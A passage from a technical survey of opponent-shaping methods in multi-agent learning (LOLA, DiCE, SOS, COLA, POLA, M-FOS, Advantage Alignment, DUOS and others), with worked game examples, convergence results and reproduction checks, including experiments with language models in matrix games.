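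Another error is likely because machine learning programs usually obtain the estimate by differentiating a substitute expression that treats the sampled payoff as a constant. The first derivative is correct, but the second is wrong because the payoff should itself depend on θ. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a coin shows heads with probability θ, and the payoff is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², whose second derivative is −4, but differentiating the substitute expression twice gives −2.

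Their remedy, the DiCE estimator, multiplies each payoff by the factor

exp(τ − τ̄),

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that influenced the payoff, and τ̄ is the same number, which the program treats as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it does not change the estimated payoff. Its derivative is the derivative of τ times the factor itself. Each further differentiation therefore brings in the missing dependence again, and the estimates have the correct expected value for derivatives of any order.

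A player using LOLA-DiCE doesn't need the three-part formula. It simulates one or more gradient updates by the opponent, samples games against the updated opponent, and differentiates the resulting payoff through the whole simulation. This automatically includes both the LookAhead term and the shaping term. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with batches of 64 games, pairs of LOLA-DiCE players learned to cooperate, while original LOLA did not learn stably. The comparison covers five runs per method, and it doesn't separate the effect of including different terms from the effect of estimating them differently.

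DiCE makes the estimates correct on average, but they remain noisy because it relies on complete sampled payoffs, which vary a lot from game to game. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) adds learned estimates of future payoffs, which are less noisy but may be biased, and lets the user choose how much bias to accept for less variance.

### One step ahead

Original LOLA predicts only the opponent's next update. LOLA-DiCE can simulate K updates in a row while holding player 1's strategy fixed. In the small example with r and q, player 2's gradient depends only on r, so simulating K updates has the same effect as making the forecast K times as long, provided q stays between 0 and 1. The shaping term becomes K times as large, and player 1 reciprocates more readily.

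Neither version plans a sequence of its own strategies, such as rewarding the opponent early to exploit it later. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list this short horizon among LOLA's main limitations, along with the assumed learning rule and the noisy higher-order derivatives. M-FOS, a later method, instead learns from many consecutive opponent updates. The original cooperation result also depends on how players represent their policies. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), tit-for-tat emerged in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with tabular policies, where each of the five probabilities has its own parameter.

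## Is LOLA stable, and can it be repaired?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's shaping term moves players away from mutual defection, an equilibrium that both are better off leaving. In other games, it pushes players off an equilibrium and leaves both worse off. The LookAhead term cannot push players off an equilibrium, because it is proportional to the opponent's predicted step, which is zero there. The shaping term depends on how much the opponent's gradient would change if the player moved, which need not be zero at an equilibrium.

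### The Tandem game

Letcher and colleagues built a small game to show the problem. Two people sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. They want to minimise the losses

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term rewards forces that cancel, and the other term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. Both plain gradients equal 2(x + y − 1), so plain gradient play stops wherever x + y = 1. Each of these points is a Nash equilibrium, because each rider's loss is convex in their own force. Both losses are zero when x = y = ½.

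Under full LOLA with forecast length α, each player's gradient has three parts:

- the plain gradient, 2(s − 1);
- the LookAhead term, −4α(s − 1);
- the shaping term, −4αs.

They add up to 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)], which is zero when

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

At α = 0.1 the players settle at s = 4/3. If they share the force equally, each has a loss of 16/9 − 4/3 = 4/9 (about 0.44) instead of 0. From α = ¼ upwards they never settle. At α = ¼ the gradient is −1 everywhere, so both players keep pedalling harder.

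The riders' combined loss is lowest at s = ½, where each could have a loss of −¼. Plain gradient play doesn't reach that point, and LOLA ends up even further from it.

Suppose s = 1 and player 1 pushes slightly harder. Player 2's gradient then rises by twice the extra force, so a naive player 2 would ease off by 2α times that force, which would lower player 1's loss. This reasoning holds against a naive learner. With α = 0.1 and very small steps of equal size, s settles at 1.125 while x rises and y falls indefinitely, and the LOLA player's loss drops by 0.5 per unit of time. But when both players use LOLA, each pushes harder because it expects the other to yield, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

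The choice between the two learning rules is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma in this game. LOLA does better than naive learning against either kind of opponent, but both players do worse when both use LOLA than when both learn naively.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' repair, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the shaping term but weakens it where it would do harm. Let ξ be the joint gradient of the players' losses and H its matrix of derivatives. A **stable fixed point** is a point where ξ = 0 and uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every direction u. A fixed point is a **strict saddle** if H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, so plain gradient play moves away from it in some direction.

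The SOS gradient is

ξ_LA − pαχ,

where ξ_LA is the LookAhead gradient, −αχ is the shaping term and p is a number between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0 gives LookAhead and p = 1 gives full LOLA. At every step the players choose the largest p that respects two limits:

- If the shaping term points against ξ_LA, it may cancel at most a fraction a of it.
- If the length of ξ is below a threshold b, p may not exceed the square of that length.

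The user picks the constants a and b, both between 0 and 1. In the Tandem game with α = 0.1, LOLA comes to rest at s = 4/3, where the shaping term exactly cancels the LookAhead gradient. With a = b = ½, the first limit halves the shaping term there, so the players start moving back towards s = 1. By s = 1.1 the second limit applies instead, and p is only 0.08. At s = 1 the gradient ξ is zero, so p is also zero and the players stay there.

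For small enough α, Letcher and colleagues proved that in games with any number of players and smooth losses:

- LookAhead and SOS both converge to a stable fixed point from every start close enough to it, provided that H is invertible there.
- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the original game.
- From a random start near a strict saddle, SOS and LookAhead converge to that saddle with probability zero.

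The proof for SOS relies on the second limit. Near a fixed point, p is the squared length of ξ, so p and its first derivatives are zero at the fixed point, and the linearised dynamics are exactly those of LookAhead. For LookAhead, H either already pulls play inwards along a given direction or only rotates it. Where H only rotates play, as in the game f = xy, the forecast adds an inward pull of order α.

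These theorems are weaker than they look. The Tandem game itself falls outside the convergence theorem because its fixed points form a line, which means H is not invertible. In normal-form games, an interior equilibrium meets the definition of a stable fixed point only if the players' effects on each other cancel exactly, as with monotone games. In the siege game from the section on harmonic games, the fortress's choice shifts the army's payoff difference by 5 and the army's choice shifts the fortress's by 6, so the equilibrium fails the definition even though short forecasts stabilise it. It would meet the definition if the fortress's payoffs were measured in units 6/5 as large.

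Avoiding strict saddles can also keep players from an equilibrium. The only equilibrium of Shapley's game is a strict saddle, so by the third theorem SOS with small α almost never reaches it. None of the theorems shows that SOS is more likely to reach a good stable fixed point than a bad one. SOS is practically LookAhead near a fixed point, so shaping can influence only which neighbourhood the players enter.

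In 2018, Letcher and colleagues ran SOS and LOLA 300 times each on the Tandem game. The average loss was 0 for SOS and 4/9 for LOLA, as the formulas predict. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did. They also trained a generative adversarial network to reproduce a mixture of several normal distributions. Plain gradient steps failed. LookAhead eventually covered the whole mixture, but very slowly, while SOS covered it within a few thousand steps. LOLA also covered it, but often drifted away after 8,000 to 10,000 steps.

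SOS can give up gains in exchange for stability. In the Tandem game, with the same constants as above, an SOS player facing a naive learner settles at s = 1, whereas a LOLA player would keep gaining indefinitely.

### When both players anticipate LOLA

A natural explanation for the Tandem failure is that each LOLA player wrongly assumes its opponent is naive. Willi and colleagues tested this by correcting each player's model of its opponent.

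One correction is **higher-order LOLA**. Level 0 is the plain gradient step, level 1 is LOLA, and a player at level n + 1 assumes that its opponent is at level n:

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∂/∂x L₁(x, y + h₂ⁿ),

with the mirror-image rule for player 2. A pair of update functions f₁ and f₂ is **consistent** if each player's update is the right LOLA response to the other's actual update:

f₁ = −α ∂/∂x L₁(x, y + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∂/∂y L₂(x + f₁, y).

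Willi and colleagues proved that if the higher-order updates and their derivatives converge as n grows, the limit is consistent. But the updates need not converge. In the Tandem game with α = 1, the level-n update is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s),

which doubles its constant at every level. For general α, each update has the form as + c, and one more level replaces a by −2α(1 + a)². Repeating this converges only when α is below 3/8. Their measurements agree. At α = 0.1, the squared mismatch between the two sides of the consistency equations falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at level 6, while at α = 1 it grows from 128 to 131,072.

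Consistency does not cure the arrogance, however. At a resting point of a consistent linear rule in the Tandem game, the equations reduce to (1 + a)s = 1 and a = −2α(1 + a)², which together give

s² − s = 2α.

When the players share the force equally, each player's loss is s² − s. At α = 0.1 they rest at s = 1.17 with a loss of 0.2, so correcting the model removes about half of LOLA's loss. The rest remains because a is negative. If player 1 pushes one unit harder, player 2 will yield by 0.146 in its next update. Each player now predicts the other correctly, but both still push too hard. Willi and colleagues concluded more generally that consistency does not preserve stable fixed points, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

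The extra levels of anticipation that Selten studied do not move the equilibria, because his players predict their opponents without trying to influence them. Competitive gradient descent, a 2019 method by Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar, takes this kind of anticipation to its limit. At each step, the players move to the equilibrium of a bilinear approximation of their game. Willi and colleagues proved that expanding the rule as a series recovers higher-order LookAhead, not higher-order LOLA as Schäfer and Anandkumar had claimed. In the game f = xy the full rule is exactly the proximal point step, and in the Tandem game it comes to rest at s = 1. As expected of a rule without shaping, it learns mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

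Willi and colleagues introduced COLA (Consistent LOLA) to find consistent updates even where higher-order LOLA diverges. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks, trained to minimize the mismatch in the consistency equations over a chosen range of strategies. The players then use the trained networks to update their strategies as they learn the game. COLA needs derivatives only up to second order, whereas each extra level of higher-order LOLA requires derivatives one order higher.

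Consistent updates are not unique. In the Tandem game with α = 1, both −2(s + 1) and −½(s − 2) solve the equations. Play diverges from its resting point under the first and converges in a single step under the second. If the two players picked different solutions, their forecasts would not match each other's actual updates. In practice, though, separate training runs of COLA mostly found similar functions.

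Consistency does help at long forecasts. Willi and colleagues proved that in the game f = xy, LOLA and SOS diverge from every start except the equilibrium if α is above 1. Any linear consistent rule converges for every α, and faster for larger α. It multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)²

per step, so the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.985 at α = 0.1, about the same as under LOLA, and by 0.47 at α = 1.

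The 2022 experiments with COLA gave mixed results. In an ultimatum game, player 1 proposes to split $10 either five and five or eight and two, and player 2 can reject the unequal split so that both get nothing. At a long forecast, only COLA reliably reached the fair split, and at short forecasts every method reached the unfair one. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods defected at α = 0.03. At α = 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy that only resembled tit-for-tat. COLA's networks also solved the consistency equations poorly in that game. At α = 0.03 their mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, so they were less consistent than the rule they were meant to improve on.

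### Making the update independent of the parameters

Another weakness of LOLA is that its stability can depend on how the players parameterize their actions. Suppose the tandem riders control u and v, with x = 2u and y = 2v. The game and the available forces have not changed. But the gradient with respect to v is twice the gradient with respect to y, and each unit of v moves y by two, so the same step size moves y four times as far. A forecast length of 0.1 now acts like 0.4, which is above the limit of ¼, so players who used to settle at s = 4/3 now diverge.

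*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* showed the same sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA succeeded with tabular policies but failed after an invertible change of parameters that left the set of possible policies unchanged. Two neural networks with different weights but the same behaviour also had very different policies after a single LOLA update. Opponent modelling makes the problem worse, because LOLA's update depends on which of the equivalent sets of parameters the modeller chooses.

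The paper's remedy, POLA (proximal LOLA), replaces the gradient steps with penalised minimisation. Player 1 moves to the strategy x″ that minimises

L₁(x″, y′(x″)) + β_out D(x, x″),

where y′(x″) is the strategy y″ that minimises L₂(x″, y″) + β_in D(y, y″). The function D measures how differently two policies behave, for example by the average KL divergence between their action probabilities, and the two weights β control how far the players may move. LOLA is what remains if one replaces the losses by their linear approximations and D by the squared distance between parameters.

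If two sets of parameters describe the same policies, the POLA theorem guarantees that they still do after the update. This follows because the losses and D depend only on behaviour. The proof assumes that each minimisation has a unique solution, which isn't true for neural networks. The paper argues that this causes no trouble in practice, because its algorithms approximate the minimisation with gradient steps.

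Invariance is a different property from stability, and POLA has no convergence theorem. Applied to the Tandem game, with squared distance divided by 2α as the penalty on player 2, the proximal rule rests at

s = 1 + 2α + 4α².

So it also moves the players away from the equilibria, though it converges for every α. The table compares the resting points at α = 0.1. "Exact" LOLA differentiates the loss at the predicted point instead of using a first-order approximation.

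| Rule | x + y at rest | Loss of each player when x = y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, LookAhead, competitive gradient descent, SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Proximal LOLA, squared distance | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| LOLA, exact | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA, first-order | 1.33 | 0.44 |

In the 2022 experiments, POLA made cooperation much more reliable. The paper varied the benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and counted how many of 20 runs found tit-for-tat. LOLA with neural networks failed when the benefit was small, while an approximate form of POLA succeeded with both tables and networks and kept most of its success after the change of parameters. With recurrent networks that remember the whole history, LOLA players often learned to always defect, while POLA players almost always cooperated with each other and defected against an opponent who always defects. In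 the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, POLA players came close to the maximum cooperative score, while LOLA players soon learned to defect. However, POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update, and the players in these experiments had a perfect simulator.

### Shaping first and removing it later

SOS reduces shaping whenever the gradient gets small. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) instead reduce it on a schedule. They study Meta-MAPG, a 2021 method that differentiates through several future updates by all the players. Its update is the plain gradient plus λ times a correction. The correction has an own-learning part, which accounts for the player's influence on its own later updates, and a peer-learning part, which corresponds to shaping.

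Their first result is for a fixed λ. If an equilibrium attracts plain gradient play strongly enough, the resting point moves away from it by an amount of order λ, much as LOLA's moves by about 2α in the Tandem game. If the correction also pulls towards the equilibrium, they can prove convergence to the shifted resting point from a larger region. That region is only a lower bound on the true basin of attraction, so a larger one does not prove that more starting points lead to the equilibrium.

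The second result gives conditions under which the shift disappears. Let η_n be the step size and λ_n the shaping strength in round n, and suppose the players stay inside the proved region of attraction of an equilibrium. If the sum of η_n is infinite but the sums of η_n² and η_nλ_n are finite, play converges to the original equilibrium with probability one, even with noisy gradients. Step sizes that shrink like 1/n satisfy these conditions if the shaping strength also shrinks like 1/n or is zero. The theorem assumes that the plain gradient pulls play inwards from every direction, which excludes the equilibrium of matching pennies, where the plain gradient only rotates play.

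Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the idea in the stag hunt, a game in which two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. Plain gradient play reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of 441 starting points on a grid, and Meta-MAPG reached it from 42.6%. They also identified which part of the correction mattered by removing parts of it.

| Success at reaching cooperation, 100 runs | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
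|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning part only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning part only | 42% | 32% |
| Both parts | 42% | 37% |

In the stag hunt, removing the shaping after a warm-up made no measurable difference, with 42.5% success against 41.25% for constant shaping over 80 runs. The experiment supports shaping as a way to select an equilibrium, but doesn't show that the cooling schedule is needed. The evidence with neural networks is weak. In a cooperative cooking game, peer learning had the highest average score, but mainly because of one run out of 25, and the version that switched shaping off at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs.

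### What no repair yet guarantees

All the convergence theorems in this section are local, including the one for *MultiLRSGA* (2026), a method that adjusts gradients for stability in games with many players. Under this method, play converges exponentially to a stable Nash equilibrium if the players start near the equilibrium and their estimates of certain second derivatives are close to the true values.

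Global guarantees face an obstacle similar to the loop of equilibria in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies points where no player can gain, to first order, by a small move. It gives a quadratic zero-sum game on a box in which these points form a six-edge loop plus one isolated point. In this game, no continuous, deterministic rule that stays still at every such point can make the whole set a stable attractor for all starting points. The same barrier holds for approximate versions of these points throughout a positive-volume family of quadratic zero-sum games, so it does not depend on a rare coincidence of payoffs.

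LookAhead is a rule of this kind when its forecasts stay inside the box. LOLA is not, because it moves away from some of the points. The theorem does not strictly apply to SOS, because its p can change discontinuously.

Except for the noisy version by Shcherbinin and colleagues, the theorems also assume that everyone follows the same rule with exact gradients. In a real interaction a player would have to find out how its opponent learns. Lee and colleagues point out that SOS, COLA and POLA still need the opponent's payoffs, learning rule and parameters, although a POLA player can do without the parameters by fitting a model to observed actions. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, refinements such as SOS and COLA also keep LOLA's noisy derivatives and short horizon.

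## Do later opponent-shaping methods work better?

LOLA looks only a few opponent updates ahead, needs the opponent's payoffs and assumes the opponent uses a particular learning rule. Later methods remove some or all of these limitations. They exploit naive learners far more effectively than LOLA, and several cooperate with copies of themselves. However, what they learn depends heavily on the opponents they train against.

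### Planning over the opponent's whole learning path

The small prisoner's dilemma used earlier to explain LOLA's shaping term also shows why a longer horizon helps. Player 1 cooperates with probability r after player 2 has cooperated, and player 2 cooperates with probability q. A naive player 2 raises q whenever r is above ½, and player 1 earns −2 + (2 − r)q per round. If player 1 plans far enough ahead, it can keep r just above ½ until q reaches 1, and then earn almost −0.5 per round. The LOLA player ended up with −0.65.

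Now suppose player 1 plans over many episodes, each a long run of rounds after which player 2 updates. Suppose also that q starts at ½ and player 2's step size is 0.3. Player 1 sets r to 1 for two episodes and earns −1.5 and then −1.2, while q climbs to its maximum of 1. Player 1 then cuts r to ½. Player 2 no longer gains by changing q in either direction, so q stays at 1 and player 1 earns −0.5 in every later episode. If player 1 knows when the interaction will end, it can defect throughout the last two episodes and earn 0 and −0.6 before player 2 has fully adapted.

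Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, turned this kind of planning into a learning problem. Their method, M-FOS, places a **meta-game** on top of the original game. Each move in the meta-game is a choice of policy for the next episode, the state consists of both players' latest policies, and the payoff is what the player earns in that episode. The opponent updates between episodes by its own rule, which the shaper doesn't need to know. As long as that rule stays the same, the shaper can treat the opponent as part of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change a policy, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates the best of many candidate networks. Neither requires the noisy second derivatives that LOLA uses.

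They let each pair of learners play the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 updates. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS, naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A player who always defects earns at least −2 per round, so the naive learner did worse against M-FOS than it would have by always defecting. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the opponent cooperates, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection, and the opponent's gradient steps never adapt to either in time. Against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and best-respond to it, M-FOS earned −0.71 with a policy close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. These strategies make cooperation the opponent's best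 reply but give the extortioner most of the gain.

The result against LOLA is less solid than it appears in the table, because Lu and colleagues reported the better of their two optimisers for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but when trained with PPO it ended at about −1.03 for both players, which is almost full cooperation.

In matching pennies, M-FOS earns 0.20 per round from a naive learner by keeping it cycling and staying one step ahead. LOLA, like other anticipatory rules, damps the cycle and approaches the equilibrium, earning 0.02 per round.

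M-FOS uses separate networks for playing and for shaping. SHAPER, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), merges them into a single recurrent network. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, the network's inputs describe the current episode so far, and its hidden state, which carries over between episodes, records how the opponent has been learning.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found an error in how earlier methods assign credit. A naive learner usually updates from a batch of B games played in parallel. One action by the shaper changes that update by an amount of order 1/B, but the update affects all B games afterwards. A shaper that credits each action only with later payoffs in the same game therefore gives the current episode about B times too much weight relative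 to later episodes. Their rule, COALA-PG, credits the action with later payoffs across the whole batch, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average. When they trained the same network on the prisoner's dilemma with M-FOS's rule, whole groups ended up defecting. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other.

### Shaping through values and beliefs

The meta-game methods need many simulated learning histories. Value-based methods avoid these simulations by assuming a rule for how the opponent chooses its actions. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the opponent's expected future payoff after that action. Player 1's policy affects Q, so player 1 can compute how a change in its own policy would change the opponent's behaviour without modelling any parameter update.

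Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified this to a product. A player's **advantage** in round t, written Aₜ, is how much better its prospects are after that round's actions than it expected beforehand. Ordinary policy gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to this advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage by

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ,

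where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for player 1. In that case, player 1 favours actions that help player 2. If the interaction has gone badly, player 1 favours actions that hurt player 2.

Tit-for-tat follows almost directly. This example uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used for LOLA, with both players cooperating half the time and γ = 0.96, and counts only immediate payoffs and the last round. Each player then expects −1.5. Cooperating now gives player 1 half a point less than its average and player 2 one point more than its own.

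| Last round (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's advantage then | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.46β |
| defect, cooperate | 1.5 | −0.5 + 1.38β |
| cooperate, defect | −1.5 | −0.5 − 1.38β |
| defect, defect | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.46β |

When β is above about 1.09, player 1 learns to cooperate after player 2 cooperates and to defect after player 2 defects. Duque and colleagues' agents learned a similar policy in ten training runs. They also proved that LOLA's shaping term is a sum of such products of advantages, under a condition on how the policies are parameterised.

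The formula takes little enough computation to use in large environments. In a game where seven agents harvest apples that regrow only near other apples, the best Advantage Alignment agent from ten runs scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit others scores 1. No other method averaged above 0.94, but the 1.63 comes from the best run and doesn't describe a typical one.

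With more than two players, the formula adds one such product for each opponent. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied this version to a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. The simulation was hardly a social dilemma until they made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective. After that change, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with added environmental rewards.

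Some opponents change their beliefs during a game without updating any parameters. In hidden-role games, such as those where spies pose as loyal teammates, each observer assigns probabilities to a player's possible roles. Sane and colleagues shape these beliefs with a method called D-BOS. Suppose an observer thinks a player is a spy with probability 0.4, and the player takes an action that spies take 30% of the time and loyal members 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 0.25. The shaper differentiates through k such updates and trains its policy to produce beliefs that lead to high payoffs. Whether it should hide or reveal its role depends on the payoffs.

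In Avalon, a five-player game of this kind, D-BOS won 56% of games when it modelled each observer separately, compared with 34% for PPO without shaping. In a visually complex game, it won 20.5% with k = 3, compared with 10.1% for PPO, but the standard error was 13.8 points. With k = 5 it won only 6.6%. Sane and colleagues proved a bound on the gradient's error, and this bound grows with the square of k because mistakes about what observers can see accumulate. They tested the agents against opponents from the same training run and left open how well the agents would play against others.

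### Learning the update rule itself

M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG produce networks in which the strategy and the learning method are mixed together. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, separates them by learning an update rule that then trains an ordinary policy. After each match of 20 rounds, the rule takes as input how often each situation occurred, how the opponent acted in it, how the player acts in it and what the player earned, along with the player's own payoff matrix. It outputs a change in the probability of each action. The rule has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

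Lee and colleagues trained the rule on lifetimes of 100 matches. They added random noise to the rule's changes and reinforced the changes that led to higher payoffs later in the lifetime than other runs from the same starting point did. In the first stage, 40% of the lifetimes were against naive learners, 40% against a copy of the rule, and the rest against opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

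They then held round-robin tournaments. The table shows the four methods that played all five games, with each game's scores scaled so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst 0. In chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Chicken is a game in which two drivers race towards each other, and each prefers that the other swerve.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
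|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS came first overall because it did fairly well in every game, though it won only the prisoner's dilemma outright. In the Coin Game it did not learn to shape its opponent. Its rule could only rescale an ordinary policy gradient step, and it learned to multiply the step by almost exactly 1.

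A control experiment gives good evidence that DUOS shapes its opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. By the last match, naive learners were cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then reran the lifetimes with DUOS playing its final policy from the first match onward. The naive learners now cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the sequence of policies had drawn them into cooperating, and not necessarily any single policy in it.

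### Which earlier results could Lee and colleagues reproduce?

Before the tournaments, Lee and colleagues set a pass mark for each earlier method and tried to reproduce its published results. These are the main checks outside the Coin Game.

| Method and result | Pass mark or published figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS exploits naive learners | −0.51 to M-FOS, −2.14 to the naive learner | −0.48 and −2.17 |
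| SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma | 3.15 per round | 2.97, entered with a warning |
| COALA-PG exploits naive learners | 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 |
| COALA-PG cooperates in mixed groups | recovery of at least 0.5 | 0.035, not reproduced |
| LOQA learns its published policy | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's |
| Advantage Alignment learns its published policy | similar cooperation probabilities | 0 of 6 runs |

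The tournaments did not include LOQA or Advantage Alignment. Small details also made a large difference elsewhere. In matching pennies, M-FOS earned 0.13 with the step size printed in its paper and 0.19 with the one in its released code, while the published result was 0.20. Reciprocator, which rewards an agent for responding in kind to its opponent, failed in all eight runs with its published formula and passed in all eight with its released code.

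The failures don't show that the original results were wrong. Lee and colleagues were testing methods that compete with their own, mostly with three runs each. They had no released code for Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiments, and the paper doesn't list the payoffs used. Still, most of the failed checks concern cooperation, while the checks on exploiting naive learners mostly succeeded. Lee and colleagues did reproduce LOLA's cooperation, and pairs of M-FOS agents trained together earned 2.99 out of a possible 3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

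### Shaping among language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can shape each other. Their method, ShapeLLM, replaces SHAPER's recurrent memory with a text prompt containing the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome. Both players are copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. The opponent updates its weights after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes.

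Two naive models learned mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When one of the models was a shaper, play moved to outcomes that favoured the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In the stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping raised the players' combined payoff. Each action was a single token such as "C" or "D", and the opponent retrained during play, so the experiment resembles the matrix-game experiments more than negotiation in natural language. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models with Advantage Alignment, because it takes little compute and had worked in complex environments.

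A model can also adapt to its opponent within a conversation, without weight updates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used this adaptation in place of the naive learner. They trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the games were against another learning model and half against a random memory-one policy, and the models weren't told which. To do well against the random policies, a model has to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves and best-respond to it.

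This ability made the models exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze such a model and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Models trained on the full mixture cooperated across ten runs, but those that trained only against other learners, or that received the opponent's identity at the start, learned to defect.

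### Exploitation, conflict and the choice of training partners

The same method can therefore produce exploitation or cooperation. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners but reaching reciprocity when two M-FOS agents train together. Exploitation isn't always bad for the naive learner. In a game where two players share the work of cleaning a river, COALA-PG made naive partners do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. In DUOS's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the naive learner earned 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection.

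Two shapers that have learned to exploit their opponents can do badly against each other. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, both players lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA learned to drive straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve, and two LOLA players averaged −85.96 per round. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which give way. When they met in chicken, they earned 0.06 and 0.26 per round, while two players that swerve earn 3 each. Both finished below the naive learner.

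Meulemans and colleagues explain when shapers cooperate instead. Against naive learners, a shaper has an incentive to move from mutual defection towards extortion. Against other shapers, who do not give in to extortion, it has an incentive to move from extortion towards cooperation. Groups containing both kinds of opponent reached cooperation, while groups of shapers alone stayed in mutual defection because no player could observe another learning. This also explains LOLA's success. Its simulated naive learner starts from the other LOLA player's current policy and moves only a little, so it resembles both a naive learner and a shaper. When Meulemans and colleagues lengthened the forecast by simulating more steps, the LOLA players tried to extort each other and their payoffs fell.

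Lu and colleagues get a similar mixture over time by starting training against naive learners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. DUOS trains partly against itself, and its copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. But both copies receive the average of their two payoffs during training, so the objective already favours cooperation between them. DUOS did much less well against agents it had not trained with, scoring 1.73 per round against M-FOS and 1.93 against SHAPER, where mutual cooperation gives 3 and mutual defection gives 1.

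Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against exploiters. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule, trained a new opponent to beat it, added that opponent to the training mixture and resumed training the rule. They measured exploitability as how much more a newly trained opponent could earn against the rule than a standard reference strategy would. Exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be due to chance, and DUOS's tournament score barely changed. The same procedure produced every exploiter, so a very different opponent could still find a weakness.

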